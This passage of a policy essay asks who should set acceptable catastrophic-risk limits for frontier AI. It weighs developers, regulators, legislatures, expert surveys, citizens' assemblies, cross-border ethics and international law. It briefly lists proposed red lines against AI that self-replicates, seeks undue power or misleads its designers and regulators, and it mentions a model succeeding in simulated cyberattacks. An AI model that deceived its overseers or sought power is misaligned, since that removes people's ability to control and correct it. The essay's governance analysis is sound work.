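Likelihood matters little in the two state laws. If the yearly chance of the attack were 50% instead of 1%, the company would have the same legal duties in California and could still release the model if its framework allowed it. If a different model were certain to contribute to one attack a year that killed 40 people and injured nobody else, its expected toll would be 20 times that of the first model, but neither state's law would treat the risk as catastrophic.

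Legislators could fix part of this without choosing a limit themselves. They could require each company to state in its framework the highest yearly chance of a catastrophic incident it will accept, and how it checks its models against that figure. The estimates would be rough and some companies would choose lax limits, but the public would know what they were.

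## Who should decide, and for whom?

If every AI company published the highest chance of catastrophe it would accept, the public would know the limits, but companies would still choose them. Regulators, legislatures and voters have set limits for other dangers. They differ in what they know, what they stand to gain and what right they have to accept a risk for other people.

### Four candidates

Developers know the most about their models because they can test them before outsiders see them and watch how people use them afterwards. But they also earn money from releasing the models and control much of what others learn about them. Liam Byrne, a British MP, told a parliamentary hearing on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript in his *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

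A developer can still set a limit that goes against its own interests, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September. But a company answers mainly to its owners and customers, and most of the people who would die in an AI-assisted epidemic don't belong to either group.

Regulators can hire specialists and compare companies, though they rely on those companies for much of their evidence. They can grow too close to an industry, as the FAA did when it left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing. They can also be too cautious, since the public blames officials for disasters more readily than for delayed cures. The FAA set its limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours under authority from Congress, which can change the law if it disagrees.

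Legislatures have a better claim to trade one group's safety against another's prosperity, because voters can remove their members. But legislators are rarely experts, are courted by lobbyists, and tend to act late. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* notes that the United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, only after several had failed.

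Congress has also set a risk limit directly. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, which set the acceptable risk at zero. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the rule came to cover pesticide residues that posed a negligible risk. Congress didn't replace it for pesticides until 1996. A fixed limit on AI could become obsolete much faster.

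The public bears the risk and knows what it values, but most people have no time to study reactors or AI models. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start a nuclear plant that their government had already built at Zwentendorf. The no side won with 50.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes, and the plant never ran. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if voters rejected it, so some people were probably voting on whether he should stay in office rather than on the plant.

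The best arrangement seems to be for a legislature to decide how much danger to accept for which benefits, a regulator to turn that decision into tests, and developers to supply the evidence. American nuclear regulation works roughly this way, except that Congress left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to choose the numbers for acceptable risk.

### Why developers decide today

A frontier model usually goes on sale unless someone stops it, and few people outside the company can stop it. The Seoul commitments and California's law let companies choose their own thresholds. Companies also replace their models within months, while a bill can take years to pass.

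Developers often say that others should help decide how much risk is acceptable. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for a "multilateral discussion" of the value judgements behind risk thresholds. Constantin reports that OpenAI, in its November proposal for shared limits, said society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told MPs that even some people in the leading AI companies had said intervention was needed. These statements may be sincere, but a company that keeps releasing models is still deciding for itself how much risk is acceptable.

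Governments have been slow to take over decisions about AI from companies. In Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026), Burnham says governments must make the biggest of these decisions. Yet Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Until then, British officials can advise companies but have no dedicated AI law they can use to overrule them.

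### What the experts preferred

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should set limits on AI. Of the 379 people invited in September and October 2024, 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to a network of policy experts run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

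| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last statement was the least popular of the 98, though it comes close to describing current practice. Participants also worried that conflicts of interest could distort the process (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

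When asked who should give input, participants ranked academic and research institutions first (1.43), then civil society organisations (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12), the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and the general public (0.66). Some participants doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. Lack of technical knowledge is a fair reason not to ask the public to estimate probabilities, but it is a poor reason to ignore their views on which risks are worth taking.

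The result is good evidence that experts reject self-regulation and weaker evidence that they agree on an alternative. A panel that includes everyone is hard to object to, and the survey had no question about whose view should prevail if its members disagreed. It also treated governments as a single body, so it can't show whether experts trust a regulator more than a parliament. People who volunteer for an international policy network may also favor panels more than other experts do.

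Only about 127 people answered the questions on who should set thresholds, and those questions covered limits on capabilities and computing power as well as on risk. Two-thirds of the participants who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada. Schuett and colleagues call their findings suggestive rather than authoritative.

### Asking the public

The NRC's 1981 workshops on its nuclear safety goals included people from industry, public interest groups and universities. The NRC later rejected the looser limit that many in the industry wanted, so the best-funded participants didn't simply get their way. But anyone who wanted to influence the limit had to follow a technical argument about reactors, which must have excluded most of the people living near them.

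Schuett and colleagues had a similar problem. Alongside their survey, the OECD held a public online consultation. The 45 participants included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker. Heim and Hooker had written two of the three papers that participants recommended most often.

Citizens' assemblies avoid this by choosing members at random. The members hear from experts, discuss the question over several days and vote on recommendations. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss AI. They made broad recommendations for European policy. No citizens' assembly is known to have set a limit on catastrophic risk.

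An assembly could reasonably decide whether faster medical research justifies a given number of expected deaths, but it would be less suited to estimating that number. Its organisers would also have a lot of influence, because they pick the speakers. At the Harvard event described earlier, an hour with one speaker raised many people's estimates of extinction risk.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants the public to have something closer to a veto. On 22 October 2025, it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The prohibition would stay in place until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for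 a Prohibition*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories.

The second condition is separate from the first, so even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would stay in place until the public wanted the technology. But the statement doesn't define buy-in, which could mean a majority in the United States, a majority of the world's population or a majority in every country.

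Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure includes both people who might accept it given enough evidence and people who oppose it regardless. Asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second. Many people may therefore care more about having a process they trust than about voting on the matter themselves.

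### A country that gains little

HSE's principle is that the people who bear a risk should judge it, but this is hard to apply across a border. Austria rejected its own reactor in 1978, but in 2000 the Czech Republic started one at Temelín, about 60 kilometres from the Austrian frontier, and Austrians had no vote on it. After protests, the two governments agreed that Austria would receive safety information but no veto. Most of the world is in Austria's position on frontier AI, since most leading developers are in the United States and China.

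Suppose AI gives everyone on Earth a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed each year. One rich country hosts the developers and gets most of the benefits, while a poor country gets very little. The table shows the dollar value of this risk, based on what people would pay to avoid it. That is $14.2 million per death prevented in the rich country and $1 million in the poor one.

| | Host country | Poor country |
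|---|---|---|
| Population | 300 million | 20 million |
| Yearly gain per person | $2,000 | $20 |
| Value of the risk per person | $1,420 | $100 |
| Net result per person | +$580 | −$80 |
| Net result for the country | +$174 billion | −$1.6 billion |

A cost-benefit analysis across both countries would show a net gain, but the poor country would face 2,000 expected deaths a year, mostly for other people's benefit.

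**A right not to be put at risk.** On this view, nobody may endanger people who haven't agreed to it, so the poor country could refuse. But an absolute right would also let any one person stop all traffic, because every driver puts pedestrians in some danger. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how high the chance of violating someone's rights must be before taking that chance is itself a violation. He saw no principled way for a theory of natural rights to draw the line.

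Nozick considered letting people impose risks if they compensate those they endanger. Because the dead can't be compensated, payment for a deadly risk would have to come before the risk is imposed. In the example, paying $80 a person would cost the host $1.6 billion, less than 1% of its net gain. But the sum is small only because people in the poor country can't afford to pay much for safety. If the host valued their lives as it values its own citizens', it would owe $1,400 each, or $28 billion. If two billion people around the world were in the same position, the total would be $2.8 trillion, 16 times the host's net gain. A government could also keep the money and leave the people at risk uncompensated.

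**A fair exchange of risks.** In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the same right but argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test, because most people both endanger others and benefit from the roads. The arrangement with the poor country fails, because that country loses overall and imposes no similar risk on the host. The host could fix this by sharing more of the benefits or by cutting the risk below 1 in 50,000, where the risk to each person would be valued at less than the $20 they gain.

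This seems the most useful of the three accounts for AI, because it specifies what developers' home countries would have to change. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as part of the system. The host might claim that its vaccines and trade already leave the poor country better off, and use that to excuse almost any new danger.

**Justification to each person.** Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They compare people's objections one at a time, so a small gain for each of 300 million people can't outweigh a severe loss to one. They disagree about whether to judge the loss before or after the event.

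Before the outcome is known, a person in the poor country can object to facing a small risk of death in return for $20, and a person in the host country can object to losing a net $580 if AI is banned. If the person in the poor country earns $1,000 a year and the person in the host country earns $60,000, the person in the poor country has the stronger objection, because an $80 loss is 8% of their income, while $580 is about 1% of the other person's. Both could accept AI with compensation or better safeguards.

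Afterwards, some people are dead, and no other person's gain of $2,000 can justify that to them. This version protects victims better, but it would also forbid electricity and vaccination, which kill a few people whom nobody could have identified in advance. Contractualists can avoid this by discounting each objection by its probability, but that makes their view nearly the same as the first version. The choice between the two matters less for extinction, because no one would survive to have gains that could be weighed against the deaths.

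Requiring every government's consent would respect national sovereignty but would probably block everything. If each of 190 governments independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about 1 in 17,000.

### What international law offers

International law gives the poor country some rights against the host. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible after fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged farms in the United States, even though a private company owned the smelter. Courts have since recognised that states have a general duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't cause significant harm in other countries.

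In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this duty in articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities. A state should require authorisation for such an activity, assess the risk, notify the states likely to be affected and consult them about a fair balance of interests. The articles cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which describes many fears about AI. If the articles were binding on the United States and applied to frontier models, the country would have to license the dangerous models and warn nearly every other country, neither of which American law now requires.

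The articles are not a treaty, however, and they leave large gaps. They place duties on states, not companies, and a state that takes reasonable care has met its duty even if a disaster follows. They cover only harm through "physical consequences", which would include an epidemic but not a manipulated election. Lawyers could dispute whether a cyberattack qualifies. Like Austria, the affected states would be consulted but have no veto.

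Responsibility is even harder to assign when the harm involves several countries. Suppose an attacker in one country uses an American model, running on a server in a second country, to start an epidemic in a third country that is poor. Several governments might have prevented it, and each could blame the others. The International Court of Justice addressed a similar problem in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It found that the duty to prevent harm applies even though emissions from many countries mix, and that a state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies. The duty would be harder to apply to AI because nobody can yet measure each country's share of the risk, as scientists can with emissions. The poor country would also struggle to bring a case against the United States or China, because neither accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction.

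### Red lines and an international body

Countries could instead agree on capabilities that no AI system may have, whatever its safeguards. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed five such red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. The red lines would forbid systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers or regulators about any of these.

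Red lines let governments agree without settling on a probability of disaster or a price for a life, but it is hard to decide when a system has crossed one. Claude Mythos Preview arguably crossed the line on cyberattacks when it succeeded in simulated attacks on a company's network, but no one has the authority to rule on whether it did. The words "undue" and "substantially" would cause similar arguments.

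Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. The guardrails would give outsiders much better information, but they don't specify how much risk is too much. A developer could satisfy the second and third by disclosing a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and letting experts confirm it.

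The timetable is also slow. Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, writes that the plan needs the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, so the group includes the governments that could enforce a limit, but most poorer countries have no seat of their own in it.

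The usual model for a permanent AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can report violations to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto any action there. An AI agency with the same design could reveal that either country had broken a limit, but couldn't do much about it.

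Aviation may be a better model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes standards that national authorities enforce, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose authorities fall short. Countries that import AI could similarly refuse to buy from developers that ignored a shared limit. A boycott wouldn't protect them from an epidemic, but it would cost the developers money if enough large markets joined. The country that gains only $20 a person buys too little AI for its refusal alone to matter, so it would need those markets to join.
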